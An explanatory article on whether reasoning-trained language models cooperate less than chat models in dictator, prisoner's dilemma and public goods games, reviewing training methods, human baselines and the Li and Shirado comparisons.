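# Do reasoning-trained language models cooperate less in social dilemmas?

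## The games and the ways of comparing models

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Economists study these situations with small games for points or money, and since about 2023 researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games. Developers now train some of these models, called reasoning models, to write out extended reasoning before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models cooperated less than non-reasoning ones, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning models free-ride, taking a share of a common good without contributing to it.

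Such findings raise the descriptive question of whether, and in which games, reasoning models cooperate less than other models, and the causal question of whether reasoning training lowered their cooperation. A clear answer to the first can leave the second open, because two models from the same company may differ in many ways besides reasoning. The causal question also bears on whether rewarding a model for correct math answers and working code can change dispositions it learned from human text. "Disposition" here means a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across situations and implies nothing about inner motives.

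### Three games

In the dictator game, one player holds a sum and decides how much of it to give to another. Li and Shirado gave the model 100 points and its partner none. A player maximising its own points gives nothing. The game is not strictly a social dilemma, because a gift moves points without creating any. It is still useful because the partner makes no choice, so a low gift cannot come from a fear that the partner will fail to cooperate.

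The prisoner's dilemma brings that guesswork back. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and four payoffs describe the result: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the "sucker's payoff") for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the customary values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player's payoffs are:

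| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this game alongside Bach or Stravinsky, a coordination game in which both players want to pick the same option and disagree only about which one.

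The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of *n* players holds an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. If *C* is the total of all contributions, a player's payoff is

payoff = *e* − *c* + (*r*/*n*) × *C*

The fraction *r*/*n* is a player's return on each unit it contributes. The game is a social dilemma when *r* is greater than 1 but less than *n*, because each contribution then increases the group's total but returns less to the contributor than it put in.

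Li and Shirado used a version with four players, 100 points each, a doubled pool and an all-or-nothing choice. The return per unit is 2/4, or 0.5. Giving 100 points adds 200 to the pool's payout, of which 50 come back to the giver and 150 go to the other three. One player's earnings then depend on how many of the others give:

| Others who give | Earnings from giving | Earnings from keeping |
|---|---|---|
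| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player earns 50 points more by keeping than by giving. But if all four players keep, each ends with the 100 points they started with, rather than the 200 each would have if all four gave. A lone free-rider among three givers gets the most, 250, while the givers get 150 each.

Keeping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one in this game is for everyone to keep. Backward induction extends this result to a game repeated a known number of times. Keeping earns more in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperation in the round before it cannot be rewarded, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.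 When the game has no known end, the prospect of later rounds can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

Li and Shirado ran most of their games for a single round, but their prompts described future interaction as uncertain. The dominance argument holds exactly for a game played once (a one-shot game), but it does not settle what a selfish player should do when there may be another round. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in one test by stating that the current round was the last. A player in their public goods game then earns exactly 1 − *r*/*n* more by keeping a unit than by contributing it.

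This literature also counts some games without a dominant strategy as social dilemmas. Liu and colleagues include a volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer among three players secures a benefit for all three, so each player's best choice depends on whether someone else volunteers. They also include an assurance game, in which a project pays its contributors only if enough players join. Joining is the best reply when the others join, so refusal may reflect caution about the others and need not be selfish. The usual measure in all these games is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which players choose the cooperative option. A low average over several games can combine these different reasons for not cooperating.

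### How a developer makes a reasoning model

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models as well as the finished models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained. The developer first trains a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which continues a text but has had little practice at answering requests. The Olmo base models did not learn only from existing human writing, because the team continued the text prediction on 100 billion tokens of selected material and deliberately included example instructions and traces of step-by-step reasoning.

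Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, the team assembled about 2.3 million examples, roughly 70% of them on mathematics, science or programming. Two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of this material, including the reasoning that precedes each answer.

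The next stage is preference training. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards answers with high predicted ratings. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model directly on the pairs. Preference training does not always use human preferences. For Olmo 3 Think, the team paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller Qwen model and treated the large model's answer as the better one, so these pairs train the model for competence more than for human taste.

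Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for its result and leaves it free to use whatever reasoning leads there. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each with the known solution or runs the code, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and another language model judged the answers where no mechanical check was possible. A reward for a correct sum has nothing to do with how a player treats other players, so if this stage changes cooperation, it does so as a side effect.

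Olmo 3 Think had most of its reasoning ability before outcome-based reinforcement learning, although Li and Shirado describe the models they tested roughly as products of that stage. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning alone and 71.6 per cent at the end of training. The team's previous 32-billion-parameter chat model had scored 4.6 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues also produced a variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model with no imitation stage in between.

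Developers can make a reasoning model in at least two ways, by rewarding results and by training it to imitate a model that already reasons, and many use both. This makes it harder to identify the cause of any drop in cooperation. If cooperation falls during supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning may still be an indirect cause, because the examples may come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and a model that learns to copy its reasoning may also copy how it plays games.

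### Four comparisons

Step-by-step prompting changes the request but not the model, so training cannot explain any difference between the conditions. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, list a set number of reasoning steps before its conclusion in the public goods game. They ran 100 trials in each condition and asked again whenever the list was the wrong length. This design cannot show what reasoning training does, and the steps a chat model writes on request may not resemble those of a model trained for thousands of hours on mathematics. The wording of the request can also steer the answer. In a second condition, the researchers showed GPT-4o its own first choice and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. A fall in giving after that might come from deliberation, but the mention of outcomes or the hint that the first answer was unsatisfactory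 could have the same effect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tests the opposite change, with a setting in which models choose without written reasoning.

Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off. Li and Shirado tested several such models both ways, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a cleaner comparison than prompting a model to reason, because the model uses the kind of reasoning its developer trained and the experimenter need not tell it how to deliberate. The comparison isolates the effect of that reasoning at the moment of choice, but it misses any change that training made to the model in both settings. If reasoning training had lowered cooperation equally in both, the comparison would show no difference. Turning thinking off also doesn't restore the model as it was before reasoning training. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, for example, combines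 both modes in one model, and according to Liu and colleagues, one of its reinforcement learning stages, for instruction following, ran in the non-thinking mode.

Most of the early evidence compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same developer, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. An advantage of this comparison is that it can capture the effects of training, but it can also capture almost any other difference between the models. Li and Shirado assumed that such pairs share their training data and basic design because their release dates are close; GPT-4o appeared in May 2024 and o1 in December. That is a reasonable assumption given how little the developers disclose, but it is still a guess. Even models built from the same base can differ in several ways. Olmo 3's Instruct models were fine-tuned on different examples from its Think models, and their preference data favoured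 short answers. Results for the same pair can also vary between experiments. DeepSeek's R1 cooperated less than its V3 in Li and Shirado's games but more in those of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

A subtler problem with these pairs is the order of the options. Li and Shirado always listed the cooperative choice as Option A, and they leave position bias, a model's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list, to future work. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that conversational models' choices between gambles depended strongly on the order of the options, while reasoning models' choices hardly did. A non-reasoning model that favoured the first option would look more cooperative than it is. This probably does not explain all of the 2025 result, because the reasoning models also gave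 less in the dictator game, where models state a number instead of choosing from a list.

In the same study of gambles, which involved no other player, 20 models were tested. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a maximiser of expected payoff, against less than 0.5 for their conversational counterparts. Reasoning training may therefore make a model better at maximising whatever payoff the prompt describes. If so, it could lower cooperation in one-shot dilemmas without separately changing how the model treats others. Ge and colleagues also examined the stages of training in open models. They found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggested that supervised fine-tuning was the likely source of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

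That last step is the fourth comparison, between successive checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. It comes closest to answering the causal question, because each copy differs from the one before only by the training in between. Liu and colleagues compared three checkpoints (base, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further optimisation) in each of seven model families. For Nemotron-Cascade, they compared seven checkpoints: the base model and those saved after supervised fine-tuning, after RLHF, and after each of four successive stages of reinforcement learning, on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair.

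Comparing checkpoints has its own difficulties. The most serious is that some base models cooperate almost always, whatever the payoffs. The base version of SmolLM2, a small open model, contributed in at least 99.8 per cent of decisions in the repeated public goods game, whether the return per unit was 0.4 or 0.8. This could reflect generosity or a fixed habit of picking one label. If it is a habit, a later fall in cooperation might mean only that the model had begun to take account of the payoffs. The order of training matters as well, since a mathematics stage may have a different effect after RLHF than it would on a base model. A checkpoint's name can also be misleading about its earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues started the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B from the fine-tuned Think model, so a checkpoint that looks like the beginning of a non-reasoning line had already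 learned from reasoning traces.

Four of these seven families reached their last checkpoint through DPO and two through RLHF. Only DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, reached it through reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. That family and the later stages of Nemotron-Cascade are therefore the main places in the study to look for an effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning, the training most closely associated with reasoning models.

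## How much language models give compared with people

Studies that find reasoning models cooperate less compare them with chat models, and the chat models of 2023 and 2024 often gave more than people do. A reasoning model can therefore give much less than a chat model and still be no more selfish than a person. To interpret the difference, it helps to know how people play each game and why the chat models were so generous.

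### What people do

In the dictator game, people give away an average of 28.3 per cent of the sum, according to Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), which pooled the results of 616 experiments. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, used that figure to check their own collection of 94 standard experiments, in which the average was 30.6 per cent. Few people give the average amount. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution, 34.7 per cent of people kept everything, 25.9 per cent gave exactly half and 8.5 per cent gave it all away. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of the results, but found that people gave significantly less if they could also take money from the other player.

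For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a human cooperation rate of 37 per cent, which they took from a meta-analysis. That is a reasonable round figure, but human cooperation varies a great deal with the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, studied this variation across 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Her analysis describes each game by ratios of the four payoffs T, R, P and S:

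- risk = (P − S)/P, the share of the payoff that a player loses by cooperating against a defector
- temptation = (T − R)/T, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, as a share of T
- efficiency = (R − P)/R, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, as a share of R

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played either once or with changing partners. The fitted equation is

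cooperation rate ≈ 0.370 − 0.255 × risk + 0.003 × temptation + 0.291 × efficiency

The 0.370 is the cooperation rate the equation gives when all three ratios are zero, not an average. For the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, risk is 1, temptation is 0.4 and efficiency is about 0.67, so the equation predicts that about 31 per cent of people will cooperate. This prediction is rough because the three ratios account for about a third of the variation between games. In their own experiments, Gächter and colleagues also found that temptation reduced cooperation, while risk had no significant effect.

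In one of those experiments, cooperation reached 65 per cent among the 62 students who played. The payoffs were 12, 10.8, 4.8 and 4.6, so defecting earned a player only 1.2 more against a cooperator and 0.2 more against a defector. A model's cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless people have played with the same payoffs.

The same is true of public goods games. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. People contributed more when the return on each unit was higher, when they could talk to each other and when the group stayed the same. They contributed less when they had played before, when some players started with more than others, and when the experimenter first asked them what they expected the others to do.

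*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people more directly, using a game that people had already played. Each of four players could contribute up to $20 and then received half of the total. One model always contributed exactly half of its money, significantly more than people contributed on average.

### Chat models of 2023 and 2024

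Brookins and DeBacker gave GPT-3.5 instructions much like those human subjects receive, and assigned it the role of an undergraduate. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the prompts. In the dictator game, the model had 10 euros and could give any part of it to a stranger. It gave more than people do on average and never kept the full amount, whereas about a third of people do.

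The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma told GPT-3.5 to pretend to be a human playing a single game and to choose A or B without explaining its reasoning. The model cooperated 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people, but about 28 per cent of its responses contained no clear answer. Wang and colleagues list this study among those that discarded invalid answers and kept asking. If the 65.4 per cent is a share of the clear answers only, about 47 per cent of all responses were cooperative, which is still above the rate for people but much closer to it.

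GPT-3.5 may also not have been responding to the payoffs at all. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which the model played four games, each set in a context such as a business meeting. GPT-3.5 mostly followed one strategy per context, whichever game it was playing, and it sometimes misjudged which of two payoffs was larger. GPT-4 tended to mistake the other games for a prisoner's dilemma, although it could cooperate where cooperation made sense. A high cooperation rate from such a model may be a response to the story in the prompt and have little to do with the conflict between private and common gain.

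In a 2024 PNAS article, Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT models with people across a wider set of games, covering altruism, fairness, trust, risk and cooperation. Researchers now often use their games, including the $20 public goods game above, and their human data as a benchmark. Their results are also consistent with other evidence that chat models are generous. When a Llama model gave away 46.4 per cent in a 2026 experiment, the researchers described the result as close to the levels that Mei and colleagues and several other groups had found.

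Studies of repeated games found less cooperation. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play many two-player games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 stopped cooperating after the other player defected once, even when that player cooperated in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger, and some people use it too.

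This behaviour was easy to change. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt pointed out that the other player could make mistakes. Asking it to predict the other player's move before making its own led to more joint cooperation when it played with people. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* covers both projects and concludes from the early studies that models varied in strategic skill and that extra information in the prompt easily influenced their play.

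Early results for groups conflicted. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment in which copies of Claude 2.1 played a repeated public goods game on a network where one player never contributed. That player's neighbours cut their contributions sharply, and the neighbours' neighbours cut theirs by less. In another experiment, copies of GPT-3.5 responded to a free-rider by contributing more to make up for the loss, which, unlike the Claude copies' response, looks like unconditional generosity.

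### How stable the generosity is

Wang and colleagues compared four newer models with the human data from Mei and colleagues, collecting 100 valid answers from each model in each role. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave significantly more than people in the dictator game, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. In the public goods game, only DeepSeek-V3 contributed more than people, and Qwen contributed less. The excess giving is therefore clearest in the dictator game, and even these four non-reasoning models differed in how much they cooperated.

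The models' answers also varied less than people's. GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 every time, and DeepSeek-V3 always put half of its money into the common pool. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, the average standard deviation was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o still passed a statistical version of the Turing test, in which the researchers drew one model answer and one human answer and asked which was more typical of people. An even split does well on this test because many people choose it, even though a group of people would not all split evenly.

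The answer format also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with a list of 21 options, the average answer changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role. Comparisons between studies that ask for an amount and studies that offer only "give" and "keep" therefore need caution. Li and Shirado offered only those two options in their public goods game, and GPT-4o cooperated almost every time, whereas its contributions in the $20 game did not differ significantly from people's.

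To test wording in more detail, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and put each one to eight models ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed before the user's message). Most models leaned towards an even split under all these conditions. When they departed from it, they usually gave away more than half, except for Qwen, which more often kept the larger share.

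Some models were much more consistent than others. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, and gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, while people tend to become less so. Short system prompts, such as one telling the model it is a helpful assistant, had little effect on most models. The longer system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including some from Google and OpenAI.

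Human giving also depends on wording, so a model's sensitivity to wording does not by itself show that its generosity is empty. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "community game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". In another experiment, people were more willing to give when the instructions described giving as donating rather than as boosting the other player. These wordings differ in social meaning, though, unlike "BTC" and "Bitcoin".

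The studies so far measured only the choices models made. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, while it played the dictator game. With a neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4 per cent on average. It gave 49.1 per cent when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision-maker, and 22.1 per cent when that word was changed to "selfish". The model therefore gave almost as much with a neutral prompt as it did when prompted to be generous.

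The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many simpler components called features. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, and sorted some of them by the kind of task in which they were usually active. Of these, 327 were more active in quick, associative judgments, and 328 were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

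To test whether these features caused the giving, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with their values under the selfish prompt. Replacing the multi-step group lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the associative group and 0.6 for a random set of the same size.

They also combined the features of both groups into a single direction and pushed the model along it under a neutral prompt. This changed the model's behaviour in games they had not used to find the features. In a trust game, where an investor gives money to a partner who may return some of it, the model's average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent with a push towards generosity and fell to 2.8 per cent with a push the other way. Contributions in a public goods game moved in the same directions. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly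 changed, so the push was not simply making every number larger or smaller.

This is the best evidence that at least one model has something like a disposition. It also complicates the idea that models are generous by reflex and become less so when they deliberate, because the features linked to fairness, which promoted words such as "split" and "equal", mostly belonged to the multi-step group, while those linked to self-interest appeared in both groups. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small model without reasoning training, so the result may not carry over to models that reason at length. The result also does not show whether the features formed during text prediction or during the chat training that followed.

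### Why chat models give more than people

People give about 28 per cent on average, and roughly a third of them keep everything. Most chat models match neither figure, which counts against perhaps the simplest explanation of their giving, that they imitate the people who wrote their training text. Nor do the models that repeat a single answer choose the most common human one, since they split evenly and people most often keep everything.

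Training text, however, includes a great deal of fiction, advice and moral argument, and the people in it may behave better than real people do in experiments. One experiment, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and ChatGPT* (2023), had GPT-4 play the dictator game as 148 literary characters from the seventeenth century to the present. GPT-4 made selfish decisions 41 per cent of the time for seventeenth-century characters and 21 per cent of the time for characters of this century, compared with 51 per cent among people. This fits the idea that models learn from text that portrays people as better than they are, but GPT-4 was a chat-tuned model, and its own tendencies may have affected how it played every character.

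This leads to a second explanation, that models reproduce what people say is right. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol did not ask GPT-4 to play the dictator game. They gave it the instructions from experiments with people and asked it to predict how 1,000 people would choose. It expected an average gift of 42.4 per cent, against the real 30.6 per cent, and it was too optimistic in 74 of the 94 standard experiments. The errors were largest at the generous end:

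| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 still overestimated human generosity when the researchers used only experiments available before 2021, around the end of its training data, even though it could probably have learned from some of these results. In the study of language and games, GPT-4 also rated how positive each choice would seem to the average person. Across 61 sets of instructions, it rated keeping everything lower on average than giving half or giving everything, which it rated about equally. A model that learned such judgments from text and used them to guide its own choices would give more than people do.

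An optimistic view of people cannot fully explain how much the models give, however. GPT-4 predicted that more than a fifth of people would keep everything, but its successor, GPT-4o, never did so in 100 dictator games. If a model sampled its choices from its own predictions of how people behave, some of them should be selfish. Something else seems to push its choices towards a fair split.

Chat training may make language models more generous. Preference training rewards answers that people like, and people may well prefer an assistant that offers to share. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol suggest this as an alternative explanation for GPT-4's optimism, though they could not identify the mechanism. Brookins and DeBacker's high rate of unclear answers also points towards chat training, since they linked it to the model's tendency to avoid committing itself on complex choices. Another result from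 Wang and colleagues points the same way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. As the responder, GPT-4o was always willing to accept as little as $1 out of $100. That could be agreeableness, but a player who cared only about money would also accept $1.

Other results suggest that chat training does not make models agreeable in general. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B had both been through chat training, yet GPT-4 did not forgive even a single defection, and Qwen2.5-7B contributed less than people to the common pool. Chat training could still teach a narrower rule, such as splitting money evenly when nobody has done anything wrong. This would explain both the even splits and GPT-4's response to defection, but none of these experiments tested it.

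People in these experiments usually play for real money, while a model that gives away $50 loses nothing. Einwiller and colleagues mention the absence of self-interest as one possible cause of the models' generosity, alongside biases from training and a reliance on fairness as the safe answer. Having nothing to lose may remove a reason to keep the money, but it gives a model no particular reason to choose an even split over any other.

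The effects of norms learned from text and of chat training are difficult to separate, partly because the people who rate a model's answers hold many of the same norms. Separating them requires comparing the same model before and after chat training. Nearly all the models in this section had already been through chat training, so their generosity cannot be attributed to human text alone. Some base models cooperate almost every time, but this does not settle where the generosity comes from either.

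If chat training produced part of language models' generosity, a reasoning model that gives less may have lost, or never acquired, a habit that developers added, with no change in what it learned from human text. People give 28 per cent on average in the dictator game, so a model that drops from giving half to giving 28 per cent has become as generous as the average person, and only a model that gives less than that has become more selfish.

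## One-shot games: the first reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Li and Shirado compared five reasoning models, released between late 2024 and the spring of 2025, with non-reasoning models from the same developers in six one-shot games. They also prompted GPT-4o to reason before choosing, and had it play repeated games in groups with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The terms "spontaneous giving" and "calculated greed" in their title refer to the hypothesis that people are generous on impulse and selfish on reflection. The study appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. An earlier preprint has the same numbers for four of the five model pairs.

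### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

The first experiment used the four-player public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, that rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it was 33 per cent. Most of the fall came with the first few steps, probably because it takes little calculation to work out that keeping the points earns 50 more than contributing them, whatever the other players do.

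Reflection, in which GPT-4o saw its first answer and responded again, lowered cooperation by 57.7 per cent. This must be a relative fall, because with 100 trials in each condition a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. The cooperation rate after reflection was therefore about 41 per cent.

Li and Shirado give an example of the steps GPT-4o set itself in one five-step trial:

1. clarify the objective
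2. analyse the consequences of cooperating
3. analyse the consequences of defecting
4. compare the outcomes
5. consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest"

That wording comes from Li and Shirado's preprint. The published version has "maximizing self-interest" in the last step, so the list is probably the researchers' summary and not the model's exact words.

The prompt described the rules and asked which option the model chose without mentioning self-interest, so GPT-4o had to choose its own objective in the first step. If it had aimed to maximise the group's total, the same comparison of outcomes would have favoured giving, since each gift of 100 points adds 200 to the payout. Reasoning leads the model to keep its points only when it reasons about how to earn the most for itself. One example cannot show how often GPT-4o reasoned this way, and the model still contributed in a third of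 the 15-step trials.

The answer format may also have contributed to the fall in cooperation. For step-by-step prompting, Li and Shirado required structured output with separate fields for the steps and the conclusion, whereas models in the other experiments answered in plain text. If GPT-4o's direct answers were also in plain text, step-by-step prompting changed both the format and the reasoning. The format change could not explain the effect of reflection, which did not require structured output.

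### Five pairs of models

The second experiment tested models that reason without being asked to. Each model played each game 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player started with 100 points and could keep them all or give them all to the other player, who received double. If both gave, each ended with 200 points, and if both kept, each ended with 100. If only one gave, that player ended with nothing and the other with 300.

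| Model | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in 100 trials | Public goods game: contributed in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 | 0 |
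| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1% | 96 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.0% | 100 | 64 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all 15 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in every comparison except DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where V3 already almost never cooperated. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models favour individual rationality over cooperation.

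Compared with people, though, most of the reasoning models were not especially selfish. They gave an average of 28.3 per cent in the dictator game, the same as the human average in Engel's meta-analysis, and only Qwen gave far less. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 23 per cent of the time on average, while the equation that Gächter and colleagues fitted to human data predicts about 26 per cent for these payoffs. Individual models' cooperation rates in that game ranged from 0 to 96 per cent, but the similarity between the models' averages and the human figures suggests that much of the gap within the pairs comes from the unusual generosity of the non-reasoning models.

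Averages also don't show how a model's giving changed. Li and Shirado report that o1 kept everything in 16 per cent of dictator games. Its mean gift of 42.0 per cent and standard deviation of 18.3 points match what 84 even splits and 16 gifts of nothing would produce, so in most trials o1 probably gave exactly what GPT-4o gave. DeepSeek-R1's standard deviation was only 4.2 points, so it gave a little over a quarter almost every time.

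In the dictator game, o1 usually gave half its points to a passive partner, but it cooperated in only 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, even though a gift was worth twice as much there. DeepSeek-V3, which does not count as a reasoning model, showed the same contrast more strongly. A preference for equal outcomes could explain both the giving and the defection. A player with this preference gives 50 points in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it wants to match its partner's choice, so it keeps its points if it expects its partner to do the same. The experiment did not measure what the models expected, so it cannot distinguish such caution from selfishness.

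Cooperation varied as much between developers as between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Claude cooperated in 96 prisoner's dilemmas with thinking on, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 without reasoning. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-4o and o1. Without the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, each non-reasoning model cooperated at least 95 times and each reasoning model at most 16 times. With those pairs included, whether a model reasons is not enough to predict whether it will cooperate.

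### Other differences within the pairs

OpenAI and Google have disclosed too little to show whether their pairs differ only in reasoning, but DeepSeek has published a good deal about how it trained V3 and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained R1 from the base model, V3-Base, rather than the finished chat model, V3. The two models therefore went through different post-training, although R1's training reused some of V3's examples for non-reasoning tasks.

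R1's reinforcement learning also covered more than reasoning. DeepSeek used about 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with 66,000 general prompts meant to make the model helpful and harmless. The general prompts made up about 45 per cent of the total, and their training data consisted of ranked responses. R1's lower cooperation could come from the reasoning, from either kind of reinforcement learning or from an interaction between them.

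V3 is also an imperfect example of a non-reasoning model, because DeepSeek had already used data from R1-type models to improve its reasoning in mathematics and coding (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). When DeepSeek tested this method on an older model, that model's answers to a set of mathematics problems became nearly twice as long on average. V3 may therefore have reasoned in its visible answers, which Li and Shirado did not restrict to a single choice. That could help explain why it defected so often in the prisoner's dilemma, though it still split the money almost evenly in the dictator game.

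The Claude and Qwen pairs allow a cleaner comparison because each is one model with its thinking mode off and on. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) confirms that the mode does not switch to a different model. Yet these two pairs gave the most divergent results of the study. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning thinking on lowered Claude's cooperation by 4 points and Qwen's by 100, eliminating Qwen's cooperation completely.

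Even switching the same model between thinking and non-thinking modes can change more than whether it reasons. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the largest Qwen3 models. The models first learned to imitate long reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage added the non-thinking mode through supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. In the third stage, the examples for the thinking mode came from mathematics, code, logic and science, while those for the non-thinking mode included creative writing and role-playing.

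The team trained Qwen3-30B to reproduce the outputs of larger Qwen models instead of putting it through all these stages. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could therefore have affected its choices only indirectly, through those larger models. It may also have learned different habits for each mode from them. With thinking off, it might treat the game as a conversation or a role to play, and with thinking on, as a problem to solve. This is a guess, but it would explain how one model could cooperate every time in one mode and never in the other.

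In their preprint, Li and Shirado attribute the generosity to preference training, which rewards answers that people approve of, and the greed to reasoning techniques first developed to beat human experts at games such as poker. Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is another's loss. They suggest that reasoning models may carry over this competitive approach. In the published version, they make a similar argument about benchmarks, including board games and academic exams.

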